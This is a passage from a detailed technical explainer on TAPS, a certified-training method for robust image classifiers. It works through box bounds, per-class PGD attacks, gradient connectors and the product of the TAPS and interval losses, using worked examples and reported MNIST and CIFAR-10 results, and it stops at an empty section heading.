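If the attack stops after one step, TAPS trains on a loss of 0.47, below the true worst-case loss of 0.60. After two steps the estimate is almost exact, but only because the attack happens to fall short by about as much as the box overshoots. With more steps, the estimate is too high. In this network, five steps are enough to reach the maximum from almost any start, but in a larger one PGD can also get stuck at a local maximum, and more steps would not help.

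### Why TAPS uses boxes

A zonotope would have given the right answer here. With the ReLU rule that COLT uses, the zonotope after the first hidden layer is

z₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂

z₂ = 0.25 − 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₃

e₁ cancels when the two are added, so s is at most 1 and a perfect attack inside this region returns exactly −0.2. Mao and colleagues chose the looser region because of how the two regions behave in training.

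Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five ways of bounding the output, and certified each result with the same bounds used to train it. To measure tightness, they took a network trained without regard to robustness and plotted, for each kind of bound, the share of samples it could certify at each radius. A larger area under this curve means tighter bounds.

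| Bounds | Tightness | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| Hybrid box | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds alone | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

The hybrid box treats affine layers exactly and uses intervals at unstable ReLUs. CROWN bounds each neuron from above and below by linear functions. Zonotopes did worse than IBP in all six combinations of dataset and network tested. A tighter method beat IBP only once, when CROWN-IBP bounds reached 41.1% against 40.4% on one FashionMNIST network.

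The hybrid box shows that the problem is optimisation. Its bounds are provably tighter than IBP's on every network, so it certifies every sample that IBP certifies. The best weights for the hybrid box are therefore at least as good as the best weights for IBP. Training with it still gave a worse network on MNIST, so gradient descent must have failed to find those weights.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the bounds, one of which is discontinuity. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with one of two lines, whichever gives the smaller area. For ReLU(x + w) with x in [−1, 1], CROWN's lower bound jumps from 0 to −1 as the weight w rises past zero, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it.

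Zonotopes have no such jumps, but they do have the other property, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. The slope of the band around an unstable ReLU is u/(u − l), where both ends of the interval, l and u, depend on the weights. Each layer builds new ratios out of the previous layer's ratios. If the first layer's weights shift along the gradient, the output bound becomes a ratio of two polynomials in the size of the shift. For two hidden layers with M neurons each, the degree can reach 6M², or 60,000 when M is 100. For IBP the degree is always 1, however deep the network, so the bound consists of straight pieces. The zonotope degree is a worst case, but when the team plotted the bounds of real networks, the zonotope curves did have poor local optima where gradient descent stopped.

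COLT largely avoids this difficulty because it has already frozen the layers that shape its zonotope. TAPS keeps training those layers, so its region has to respond predictably to the weights. But the evidence for using boxes in TAPS is indirect, because Jovanović and colleagues bounded whole networks. Zonotopes might do less harm, or even help, if they covered only the layers before the cut. Mao and colleagues suggest that COLT's more precise zonotopes may be why it has slightly higher natural accuracy than TAPS in some settings.

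Later research supports this explanation and suggests that tighter bounds can overtake boxes. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and flattens sharp local optima. In one comparison, this raised certified accuracy with CROWN's bounds from 90.04% to 91.88%, but lowered it from 91.23% to 90.46% with IBP, whose loss was already smooth enough. The tighter bounds therefore gave higher certified accuracy once their loss was easier to optimise. Even so, IBP is still the usual choice for computing bounds during training, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

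### One attack for each wrong class

Running ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss inside the box gives what Mao and colleagues call the single-estimator loss:

L_single = max over z in the box of ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ(z)))

TAPS uses the multi-estimator loss instead, which moves the maximum inside the sum:

L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ exp(max over z in the box of dᵢ(z)))

PGD only approximates each maximum. With perfect attacks, the true worst-case loss would be at most the single-estimator loss L_single, which would be at most L_TAPS, which would be at most the interval loss. L_single would therefore estimate the true worst case more closely than L_TAPS. In the network with z₁ and z₂, L_single and L_TAPS are identical because there is only one wrong class.

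With more classes, the single-estimator attack can miss a misclassified point even if it finds the exact maximum of its objective. Suppose that there are two wrong classes and the box contains these three points:

| Point | d₁ | d₂ | Classified | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −0.1 | correctly | 1.03 |
| B | 0.1 | −3 | wrongly | 0.77 |
| C | −3 | 0.1 | wrongly | 0.77 |

Cross-entropy is highest at A, where both wrong classes score almost as high as the correct one. A single attack returns A, so the loss doesn't account for the misclassified points B and C. Two separate attacks return B for class 1 and C for class 2. TAPS combines the worst value for each class, 0.1 in both cases, into a loss of 1.17.

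The mismatch can be larger with more classes. On a ten-class problem, a correctly classified point has a loss of 1.46 if all nine wrong classes trail by 1. A misclassified point has a loss of only 1.31 if one wrong class leads by 1 and the others are far behind.

Separate attacks match certification better because a verifier has to prove, for each wrong class, that the logit difference is negative over the whole region. If any of the maxima is positive, the proof from that region fails, whatever values the other classes take at the same point. Separate attacks also add some overestimation. In the example, no single point gives 0.1 for both classes, so the loss of 1.17 corresponds to an output that the network cannot produce from any point in the box.

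Mao and colleagues compared the two losses on MNIST at radius 0.3, using CNN7, a network of seven convolutional and linear layers with a ReLU after each except the last. All runs also included the full interval loss, which TAPS multiplies by its own loss.

| ReLU layers attacked | Natural, single | Natural, multi | Certified, single | Certified, multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.47% | 97.94% | not reported | 93.62% |
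| 3 | 98.56% | 98.63% | 92.91% | 93.03% |
| 6 | 98.88% | 98.88% | 92.41% | 92.70% |

Single-estimator training collapsed reproducibly when one ReLU layer was attacked. The network's natural accuracy after the last epoch was 31.47%, on a dataset where almost any method exceeds 97%. Mao and colleagues conclude that separate attacks make training more stable, though they do not explain what goes wrong without them. With three or six ReLU layers attacked, separate attacks improve certified accuracy by only 0.12 and 0.29 points, or 12 and 29 of the 10,000 test images. These differences may well be real, since the certified accuracy of multi-estimator training had a standard deviation of only 0.02 points across three runs with one layer attacked. But the collapse is the stronger argument for separate attacks, because TAPS attacks one ReLU layer by default.

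### How strong the attack has to be

Since a weak attack can make the estimate too low, one might expect TAPS to depend heavily on the number of attack steps. Mao and colleagues tested this on MNIST at 0.3 with between 1 and 100 steps, starting each attack either once or three times:

| Attack steps | Natural, 1 start | Natural, 3 starts | Certified, 1 start | Certified, 3 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
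| 1 | 98.22% | 98.22% | 93.36% | 93.47% |
| 5 | 97.90% | 97.90% | 93.15% | 93.55% |
| 20 | 97.94% | 97.99% | 93.62% | 93.52% |
| 100 | 97.94% | 97.99% | 93.46% | 93.55% |

Even one step from one start beat IBP, which reached 97.60% natural and 93.15% certified accuracy on the same architecture. Mao and colleagues conclude from the table that a stronger attack slightly raises certified accuracy and slightly lowers natural accuracy. Natural accuracy clearly falls between one step and five, which makes sense because a stronger attack raises the estimated loss and so constrains the network more. The gain in certified accuracy is harder to see, because with one start the figure falls, rises and falls again as the number of steps grows, and all eight results lie within half a point of each other.

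This robustness may not hold at every split point. These runs attacked a single ReLU layer, where PGD has few places to get stuck between a random start and the worst corner of the box. A segment with five or six ReLU layers has many more such places, so the number of steps or starts could matter more there.

### How close the estimates come

Mao and colleagues tested whether TAPS estimates the worst case more accurately than other methods. For every test image, they computed the exact value of the largest logit difference with a mixed-integer program and compared it with estimates from IBP, PGD on the input (with 50 steps and three starts), TAPS, and SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial input. The exact computation is feasible only for small networks, so they used a small convolutional network trained with TAPS on MNIST, at a radius of 0.05.

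IBP can only overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD can only underestimate it, but SABR and TAPS can do either. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and that of TAPS was roughly a thirtieth. The SABR estimates also varied widely from image to image, while the TAPS estimates were "precise and concentrated", according to the team's conference poster. The network had been trained with TAPS, which could have favoured the TAPS estimates, but the ranking was the same on networks trained with the other methods.

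The errors of the box and the attack cancel only on average across images. In the network with z₁ and z₂, the estimate is 0.5 too high after five steps and 0.3 too low after one. If two images had these errors, the mean error would be only 0.1, even though each estimate was off by at least 0.3. A small mean error is therefore weak evidence by itself. But TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance of the four, which cancellation between images cannot explain. For some images, the training loss is still below the true worst case, so training does too little to make the network robust on them.

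The exact worst case cannot feasibly be computed for larger networks, but the estimates can be checked indirectly. Mao and colleagues define TAPS accuracy as the share of samples for which the network classifies all the latent adversarial examples correctly. Across their trained models, the correlation between TAPS accuracy and certified accuracy was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. TAPS accuracy was higher by an average of 1.2 points on MNIST and 0.3 points on CIFAR-10. The two were close enough that the team used TAPS accuracy to choose between models during development instead of running a slow verifier on each. The agreement also suggests that the estimates remain informative beyond the small network, at least for counting correct classifications over a whole test set.

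It is less certain that the greater precision is what makes the trained networks better. Mao and colleagues argue that it helps by reducing over-regularisation. But De Palma, Bunel and Dvijotham (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, found that closer approximations of the worst-case loss do not necessarily give a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They argue that a good loss needs a single parameter that can move it anywhere between an attack's lower bound and IBP's upper bound. They got state-of-the-art results with a weighted average of the two, without splitting the network.

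## How does the training signal get from the attack back to the bounded layers?

TAPS trains both segments at once, so every update needs the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight in the network. This is straightforward for the attacked segment. PGD finds a latent adversarial example ẑ, which then serves as an ordinary input to the later layers. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first, gives the gradients for those layers' weights and for ẑ.

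Getting gradients to the bounded segment is harder because its weights affect the attack only through the box, which is defined by the lower bound l and upper bound u of each neuron at the split point. Gradients pass easily from these bounds to the weights, since IBP is simple arithmetic. But the attack computes ẑ from the bounds using a random start, a series of steps that use only the sign of a gradient, and a choice of the best point visited. A sign stays constant until it flips, and a flip can send the attack to a different part of the box. Mao and colleagues therefore regard the derivatives of ẑ with respect to the bounds as not well defined.

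The *taps* module in CTRAIN runs the attack outside the gradient computation and returns ẑ as fixed numbers. Without a rule for passing the gradient back through ẑ, the bounded segment would get no gradient from the attack, and only the interval loss would train it. COLT has no such rule, so it freezes its early layers.

TAPS uses a gradient connector, which supplies substitutes for the missing derivatives during backpropagation and leaves ẑ and the value of the loss unchanged. According to CTRAIN's documentation, the result is not a valid gradient of the forward computation.

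### Treating each neuron separately

In principle, every coordinate of ẑ could depend on the bounds of every neuron. The chain rule for the lower bound of neuron i is therefore a sum over all coordinates j:

dL/dlᵢ = Σⱼ (dL/dẑⱼ) · (∂ẑⱼ/∂lᵢ)

The upper bound has the same formula with uᵢ in place of lᵢ. The n neurons at the split point give 2n² derivatives to specify. Mao and colleagues reduce the number to 2n by assuming that ẑⱼ depends only on the bounds of neuron j.

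For an attack with a single step, this follows from the way PGD moves in a box. Let z be the starting point, g the gradient there and ηⱼ the step size. Then

ẑⱼ = clip(zⱼ + ηⱼ · sign(gⱼ), lⱼ, uⱼ)

The bounds of any other neuron i do not appear in this formula. They don't affect the clipping, because a box limits each coordinate separately. The sign of gⱼ depends only on the starting point, so these bounds can affect it only by moving that point. If the attack draws z at random from the box, changing lᵢ also shifts zᵢ, which could change gⱼ.

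A second step breaks the independence. Suppose that the attacked segment has two inputs, p and q, and the logit difference

d = p − 0.5q + ReLU(2p + q − 2)

The attack starts at (0.5, 0.5) and moves each coordinate by 0.6 per step. The interval for q is [0, 1] and the interval for p is [0, u]:

| Upper bound u of p | (p, q) after one step | (p, q) after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
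| 1.2 | (1.1, 0) | (1.2, 0.6) |

After one step, q is the same in both rows. But with the larger bound, p has moved far enough to switch on the ReLU, so d now rises with q and the second step raises q. The final value of q therefore depends on the upper bound of p.

Mao and colleagues call independence a mild assumption for attacks with several steps, and the example partly supports them. The result for q changes only when u crosses 1, so its derivative with respect to u is zero everywhere else. The same holds for ReLU networks in general, because the signs that steer the attack change only where some ReLU switches on or off. The assumption misses jumps, which no derivative could represent anyway, but a weight update is not infinitely small and may be large enough to cause one.

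With the assumption in place, each bound needs only one derivative per attack point:

dL/dlᵢ = (dL/dẑᵢ) · (∂ẑᵢ/∂lᵢ)

TAPS uses one attack point in the box for each wrong class. The code in CTRAIN applies the connector to each point and adds the results. Different classes can therefore contribute gradients to different bounds of the same neuron.

### Binary, linear and rectified linear connectors

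The remaining derivatives depend on where the attack point lies within its neuron's interval. Let t = (ẑ − l)/(u − l) be its relative position, which is 0 at the lower bound and 1 at the upper bound. Mao and colleagues consider three connectors:

| Connector | ∂ẑ/∂l | ∂ẑ/∂u |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if ẑ = l, otherwise 0 | 1 if ẑ = u, otherwise 0 |
| Linear | 1 − t | t |
| Rectified linear | max(0, 1 − t/c) | max(0, 1 − (1 − t)/c) |

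The constant c lies between 0 and 1. It sets how far a point can be from a bound, as a fraction of the interval's width, and still send a gradient to that bound. The rectified connector becomes the linear one at c = 1 and the binary one at c = 0.

The binary connector follows from the clipping step. Moving a bound slightly moves the attack point only if clipping stopped the point at that bound, so the bound gets a gradient only in that case. But many attack points don't lie at a corner of the box, so many neurons would get no gradient. A tiny change in a bound can also switch its gradient on or off. If the loss has a local maximum at 0.2 and the attack finds it, the upper bound of the box [0, 0.2] gets the full gradient, while that of [0, 0.201] gets none.

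The linear connector removes both problems because its two derivatives always add up to 1 and change smoothly with t. Its drawback, according to Mao and colleagues, is that a point very close to one bound still sends some gradient to the opposite bound. The rectified connector sets that gradient to zero, and TAPS uses this connector with c = 0.5.

For the interval [0, 1], the three connectors give these pairs of derivatives, with the lower bound first:

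| Attack point | Binary | Linear | Rectified, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 and 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

When a neuron's two bounds coincide, t would be zero divided by zero. The attack can then return only one value, so Mao and colleagues set both derivatives to 0.5. This happens, for example, at a perturbation radius of zero, where both bounds equal the neuron's ordinary value. Half the gradient goes through each bound, and the two halves add up to the same gradient as in standard training.

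### From the attack to a weight

The small network from the account of the TAPS loss shows what the choice means for a weight. Its hidden neurons were ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1], and its logit difference was

d = ReLU(s) − 0.5 · ReLU(s − 1) − 1.2, where s = z₁ + z₂

Now give the first neuron an explicit weight, z₁ = ReLU(wx), with w = 1 as before. IBP bounds z₁ by [0, w], so the upper bound rises at the same rate as w and the lower bound stays at 0. The gradient for w is therefore the gradient at the attack point multiplied by the connector's derivative for the upper bound. With the same attack as before, starting at (0.1, 0.2) and moving by 0.2 per step, the results are these:

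| Steps taken | z₁ at the attack point | dL/dz₁ | dL/dw, binary | dL/dw, linear | dL/dw, rectified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A positive gradient makes training lower w, which shrinks the box. With the binary connector, w gets no gradient from the attack until the fifth step, although the fourth step already comes within 0.1 of the bound. The rectified connector does better, but it also gives w no gradient after one step. At z₁ = 0.3, the point is in the lower half of its interval and connects only to the lower bound, which the ReLU keeps at zero regardless of w. This can happen whenever the network is cut right after a ReLU.

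If PGD always found the exact maximum of a smooth loss, all three connectors would pass back the same gradient. Each coordinate of that maximum would lie either at a bound, where the connectors always agree, or inside the interval, where the loss would be flat in that direction and there would be no gradient to pass back. The choice of connector matters because attacks stop short of the maximum and because ReLU networks have kinks. At a sharp peak inside the interval, moving a bound slightly does not change the height of the peak, so the binary connector's zero gradient is correct. The other two connectors can pass back the nonzero slope that PGD found beside the peak.

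### Deriving the linear connector

Mao and colleagues introduce the linear connector as a remedy for the binary one's faults and do not derive it from the attack. It is nevertheless the exact derivative if the attack point keeps its relative position when the box changes. Writing the point as

ẑ = l + t · (u − l)

and holding t fixed, one gets ∂ẑ/∂l = 1 − t and ∂ẑ/∂u = t. For the point 0.2 in [0, 1], raising the upper bound by 0.1 moves the point to 0.22, and raising the lower bound by 0.1 moves it to 0.28. These shifts correspond to the rates of 0.2 and 0.8.

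The attack in CTRAIN does keep relative positions in this way, because its random start and its steps both scale with each interval's width. In terms of t, a step that covers a fraction η of the interval is

t ← clip(t ± η, 0, 1)

The formula no longer contains the bounds, so the attack ends at the same t in a slightly larger or smaller box if the random start, gradient signs and choice of best point stay the same. The linear connector therefore gives the true derivative of this attack, as long as the change in the bounds is too small to flip a sign or change which point is best. It would not do so for an attack with steps of fixed length, because those steps would not grow with the box.

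Holding t fixed is the same as holding e fixed in a zonotope a + Ae. For a box with centre μ and radius r, the attack point is

ẑ = μ + r · e, where e = 2t − 1

The point 0.2 in [0, 1] has e = −0.6. If e stays fixed, the point's derivative is 1 with respect to the centre and e with respect to the radius. Substituting μ = (l + u)/2 and r = (u − l)/2 gives the linear connector again. In principle, the same rule could send gradients through COLT's zonotopes, where the attack already adjusts e, but training would then have to handle the zonotopes' sensitivity to the weights.

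### What c = 0.5 removes

In terms of the box's centre and radius, the rectified connector at c = 0.5 changes how the point responds to the centre but not how it responds to the radius. It subtracts the smaller of the linear connector's two derivatives from both. For the point 0.2, this turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.6 and 0. The difference between the derivatives, which determines the response to the radius, is unchanged. The response to the centre is their sum, which falls from 1 to |e|, here 0.6.

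By this calculation, which is not in the paper, c = 0.5 keeps the linear connector's full signal about the size of the box but weakens the signal about its position. In an affine layer, IBP multiplies the centre by W and the radius by |W|, so the gradient through the centre changes the weights much as ordinary training would, while the gradient through the radius changes their absolute values. For a neuron whose attack point lies inside the interval, the rectified connector therefore shifts the balance from ordinary learning towards controlling the size of the box.

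At a point exactly in the middle of the box, e is zero and neither bound gets any gradient, however steeply the loss rises there. The linear connector would send half the gradient to each bound, which would shift the box without changing its width.

Changing c moves the limits of this gap. When c is below 0.5, a stretch in the middle of the interval sends no gradient to either bound. At c = 0.3, this stretch covers 40% of the interval. When c is above 0.5, a stretch in the middle sends gradient to both bounds. At exactly 0.5, every point except the midpoint sends gradient to only one bound. Mao and colleagues call this a "smooth and unique connection" on their conference poster.

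### The experiment on c

These arguments make c = 0.5 a reasonable choice, but they don't show whether it produces better networks than, say, 0.7. The linear connector is arguably the correct derivative, and the rectified one departs from it by design. Mao and colleagues therefore trained networks with different values of c between 0 and 1 and measured natural accuracy and TAPS accuracy (the accuracy on latent adversarial examples).

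The binary connector (c = 0) did poorly on both measures. TAPS accuracy peaked at c = 0.5, which matches the prediction that smaller values leave too many neurons without a gradient and larger values send gradients to the wrong bound.

TAPS accuracy suits this comparison because the connector affects only backpropagation. For any given weights, the attack and the loss do not depend on c, so higher TAPS accuracy means training reached better weights for the same objective. The result is direct evidence that the connector affects optimisation.

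The paper does not report certified accuracy for this experiment, so the result is weaker evidence about it. The gap between TAPS accuracy and certified accuracy varies between models, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points on MNIST and about 1 point on CIFAR-10. A small advantage in TAPS accuracy for one value of c might therefore disappear after certification. The paper also gives no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to know how confident to be that the peak is at 0.5 rather than at a neighbouring value.

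The paper also doesn't state which dataset, radius or split point the experiment used, and the best c could well depend on all three. The connectors differ only for coordinates that the attack leaves inside their intervals. A strong attack on a single ReLU layer probably pushes most coordinates to a bound, so c should matter less there than in a deeper attacked segment.

The choice of connector should also matter more when the attack is weak. With CTRAIN's default step size, a single step from a random start covers a fifth of the interval and reaches a bound in only about one coordinate in five. About three in ten coordinates stop in the half of the interval they were moving away from, where the rectified connector links them to the wrong bound. Yet TAPS with a one-step attack slightly outperformed IBP on MNIST at 0.3, so training seems to work even with a crude signal, at least when the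 interval loss is also used.

The experiment also lacks a run without the connector, in which the attack would train only the later layers and the interval loss alone would train the earlier ones. Such a run would show how much joint training through the attack contributes. Mao and colleagues attribute TAPS's higher certified accuracy relative to COLT to joint training, but the two methods also differ in their regions, networks and losses, so comparing them cannot isolate the connector's effect.

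CTRAIN keeps 0.5 as its default. This inherited setting may not be the best choice, because Kaulen and colleagues found in 2026 that several certified training methods improved when they tuned settings that earlier studies had simply adopted as standard. Their study did not include TAPS, so it offers no further evidence on c.

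## Why does TAPS keep the full interval loss as well?

The gradient connector lets the latent attack train the whole network without any other loss. Mao and colleagues tried this on MNIST at radius 0.3. The network withstood attacks on 94.5% of the test samples they checked, but MN-BaB certified only 17.5%. Most of the samples that were neither certified nor successfully attacked are probably robust but too hard to certify.

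The TAPS loss depends on the later layers only through their outputs at the points the attack finds. Lowering it requires correct answers at those points, but not tight bounds. In the small network with z₁ and z₂, for example, half of IBP's error came from the later layers. The TAPS loss leaves this half out, so training on it alone does nothing to reduce it, but a verifier still has to deal with it. TAPS therefore also runs IBP through the whole network and multiplies the two losses:

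L = L_TAPS · L_IBP

### The product as an "or"

Mao and colleagues interpret the product as saying that each sample should be certifiable with either TAPS bounds or IBP bounds. IBP would cover the samples that are easy to learn and certify, and TAPS would cover the harder ones. Since TAPS produces estimates rather than true bounds, "certifiable" here only means that all the estimates are negative.

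This reading comes from research on training with logical constraints. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) gives each constraint a loss that is zero exactly when the constraint holds. It translates "and" into the sum of two losses, which is zero only if both are zero, and "or" into their product, which is zero if either is zero.

Taken literally, the "or" makes the interval loss redundant, because a TAPS estimate never exceeds the IBP bound. Any sample that passes with IBP also passes with TAPS, so "TAPS or IBP" means the same as "TAPS". If both losses fell to zero on success, as in DL2, the interval loss would have no effect on a sample once TAPS succeeded.

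Cross-entropy never reaches zero, however, so the interval loss keeps some influence. By the product rule, each loss scales the other's gradient:

∇L = L_IBP · ∇L_TAPS + L_TAPS · ∇L_IBP

Suppose that there is one wrong class and that IBP bounds its logit difference by 2, so IBP cannot certify the sample. The last two columns give the rate at which the product rises with the TAPS estimate and with the IBP bound:

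| TAPS estimate | TAPS loss | Interval loss | Slope in the estimate | Slope in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| −0.5 | 0.47 | 2.13 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 2.13 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

When the TAPS loss is near zero, both parts of the gradient almost vanish. The interval part has the TAPS loss as a factor, and the TAPS part shrinks because cross-entropy flattens out as it approaches zero. Adding the losses instead would give a slope of 0.88 with respect to the bound in every row. The "or" reading is therefore roughly right for a single sample, since one that passes TAPS by a wide margin adds little to the product's gradient, even if IBP cannot certify it. But a sample that only just passes, as in the middle row, still adds a substantial gradient towards tighter bounds. A small interval loss cannot occur with a large TAPS loss.

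### Weighting the two gradients

TAPS does not use the product's gradient as it stands. It introduces a constant α between 0 and 1 and updates the weights with

2α · L_IBP · ∇L_TAPS + (2 − 2α) · L_TAPS · ∇L_IBP

At α = 0.5 both factors are 1, which gives the ordinary gradient. At α = 0 only the interval gradient remains, and at α = 1 only the TAPS gradient. Mao and colleagues state the setting as the ratio of the two factors:

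w = α / (1 − α)

The default w = 5 gives α = 5/6, so the update multiplies the TAPS term by 5/3 and the interval term by 1/3.

The sizes of the two losses also affect the balance, because the product rule multiplies each loss's gradient by the other loss. In the network with z₁ and z₂, the TAPS loss was 0.85 and the interval loss 1.17. At w = 5, the coefficients are therefore 5/3 · 1.17 = 1.95 for the TAPS gradient and 1/3 · 0.85 = 0.28 for the interval gradient, a ratio of about seven to one. In general the ratio is w · L_IBP / L_TAPS. Mao and colleagues justify the weight by pointing out that L_TAPS never exceeds L_IBP, but that inequality already favours the TAPS gradient, so the real case for w = 5 is experimental.

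Except at α = 0.5, the weighted update is not the gradient of the product. It does, however, point in the same direction as the gradient of a related loss:

L_TAPS^α · L_IBP^(1−α)

The default thus amounts to raising the TAPS loss to the power 5/6 and the interval loss to the power 1/6. De Palma and colleagues use a loss of the same form in their method Exp-IBP, but with the loss from an ordinary attack on the input in place of the TAPS loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they got the best results with an exponent near 0.1 on the interval loss, and small changes to it made the results much worse.

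### Averaging before multiplying

Training processes images in batches, and TAPS averages each loss over the batch before multiplying. Mao and colleagues do this to reduce the variance of the gradient, and they prove a theorem to support it. Let fᵢ and gᵢ be the two losses for sample i, with n samples drawn independently, and compare

P = (mean of fᵢ) · (mean of gᵢ) and Q = mean of fᵢ · gᵢ

If the losses' values are independent of their gradients, the gradients of P and Q have the same expectation, and the variance of P's gradient is no larger than that of Q's.

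The proof tracks the random variation in each sample's gradient. Q multiplies each sample's gradient of f by that sample's g, so its variance contains the mean of gᵢ². P multiplies every gradient of f by the batch mean of g, so its variance contains the square of that mean, which is never larger than the mean of the squares. For two images with interval losses of 0.1 and 1.9, the mean of the squares is 1.81 and the square of the mean is 1, so averaging first cuts this part of the variance by 45%.

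The independence assumption does not hold for cross-entropy. With one wrong class, the slope of the loss L with respect to the logit difference is 1 − exp(−L), so the loss determines the slope. P and Q are therefore different objectives, and averaging changes what the network learns as well as how noisy its updates are.

The change also undermines the "or" reading. Suppose a batch contains only the first and last samples of the gradient table, with TAPS estimates of 1 and −5. If TAPS multiplied the losses sample by sample, the slope in the second sample's interval bound would be 0.003. With averaging, it is 0.29, about a hundred times larger, because the first sample's TAPS loss raises the batch mean. So a sample that TAPS classifies safely still gets a strong push towards tight interval bounds when other samples in its batch do badly. In practice, the product works more like a weighted sum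 of the two losses, with weights that change from batch to batch.

### When the TAPS loss enters

TAPS training begins as IBP training. While the perturbation radius ε grows from zero to its target, the loss consists of the interval loss and two regularisers. Training switches to the product once ε reaches the target.

| Dataset | Total epochs | Epochs with growing ε | Epochs with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
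| MNIST | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| TinyImageNet | 80 | 20 | 60 |

(TinyImageNet is a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes.)

The gradual start prevents the boxes, and therefore the gradients, from exploding early in training. The regularisers come from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which traced the instability of IBP training to two causes. One is the choice of initial weights. A widely used initialisation widens the intervals by an average factor of √n/4 in a layer whose neurons have n inputs each, which is 45 for n = 32,768. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which keeps the expected width constant from layer to layer. TAPS also uses this initialisation.

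The other cause is that IBP training switches off too many neurons, because a neuron that is always off has an output interval of zero width.

One regulariser keeps the intervals from widening again during training. If Δᵢ is the mean interval width at layer i, Δ₀ the width at the input and m the number of hidden layers, it equals

1/(τm) · Σ max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ)

where τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, for example, a layer adds to the penalty only if its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input. The other regulariser compares the neurons that are always on with those that are always off. It adds a penalty when one group contributes much more than the other to the mean or variance of the layer's values. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the initialisation and both regularisers together lowered the verified error from 67.01%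 to 65.58%.

Shi and colleagues reduce the weight of the regularisers to zero as ε approaches its target. The pseudocode for TAPS multiplies the regularisers by ε divided by its target, which would make them strongest just before they disappear. This is probably a misprint, since Mao and colleagues attribute the regularisation to Shi and colleagues.

### Varying the weight on MNIST

Mao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST at radius 0.3 with a range of weights, and with each loss alone:

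| Training | Seconds per sample to certify | Natural | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss alone | 2.3 | 97.6% | 93.37% | 93.15% |
| w = 0 | 2.7 | 97.37% | 93.32% | 93.06% |
| w = 1 | 4.5 | 97.86% | 93.80% | 93.36% |
| w = 5 | 6.9 | 97.94% | 94.01% | 93.62% |
| w = 10 | 15.7 | 98.25% | 94.43% | 93.02% |
| w = 15 (part) | 42.8 | 98.53% | 95.00% | 91.55% |
| w = 20 (part) | 73.7 | 98.75% | 94.33% | 82.67% |
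| w = ∞ (part) | 569.7 | 98.0% | 94.00% | 45.00% |
| TAPS loss alone (part) | 817.1 | 98.5% | 94.50% | 17.50% |

The rows marked "part" cover only the test images that the verifier could process in two days. At 817 seconds per image, that is about 210 of the 10,000, so the last certified accuracy has a standard error of nearly 3 points. This error is far too small to explain a fall from 93.62% to 17.5%, but small differences in natural or adversarial accuracy between the last rows could be sampling noise.

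Adversarial accuracy stays between 93% and 95%, while the gap between it and certified accuracy grows from 0.2 points with the interval loss alone to 0.4 at w = 5, 12 at w = 20 and 77 with the TAPS loss alone. Removing the interval loss therefore mainly makes the network's robustness harder to prove. The certification times fit this explanation. If MN-BaB used its full limit of 1,000 seconds on each of the undecided 77% of samples, those samples account for about 770 of the mean 817 seconds per sample.

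The best weight therefore depends on the verifier. Between w = 5 and w = 10, adversarial accuracy rose by 0.42 points and certified accuracy fell by 0.60. A stronger verifier might have certified some of the extra robustness and moved the peak to a larger w. De Palma and colleagues likewise expect their own losses to need more weight on the interval loss when the verifier is less precise.

The w = 0 run helps show where the improvement comes from. In that run, the TAPS loss only multiplies the interval gradient by a single number for the whole batch, which changes the size of each update but not its direction. The results were close to those of IBP, so the 0.47-point gain at w = 5 must come from the attack's gradient.

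By the same reasoning, the w = ∞ run and the run with the TAPS loss alone differ only in the size of their updates, yet one network reached 45% certified accuracy and the other 17.5%. Mao and colleagues do not explain this gap. If both runs followed the usual schedule, they started with 20 epochs of IBP training, and their certified accuracy might have been even lower without it.

The interval loss can be useful even when IBP cannot certify the samples. *CTBENCH* reports that IBP certified only 28.22% of samples on a TAPS network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while MN-BaB certified 61.27%. At most 1.68% of that network's neurons were unstable, compared with at most 1.26% in an IBP-trained network. With so few unstable ReLUs, MN-BaB has few cases to split, even when the interval bounds are too loose to certify a sample.

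### Other datasets and radii

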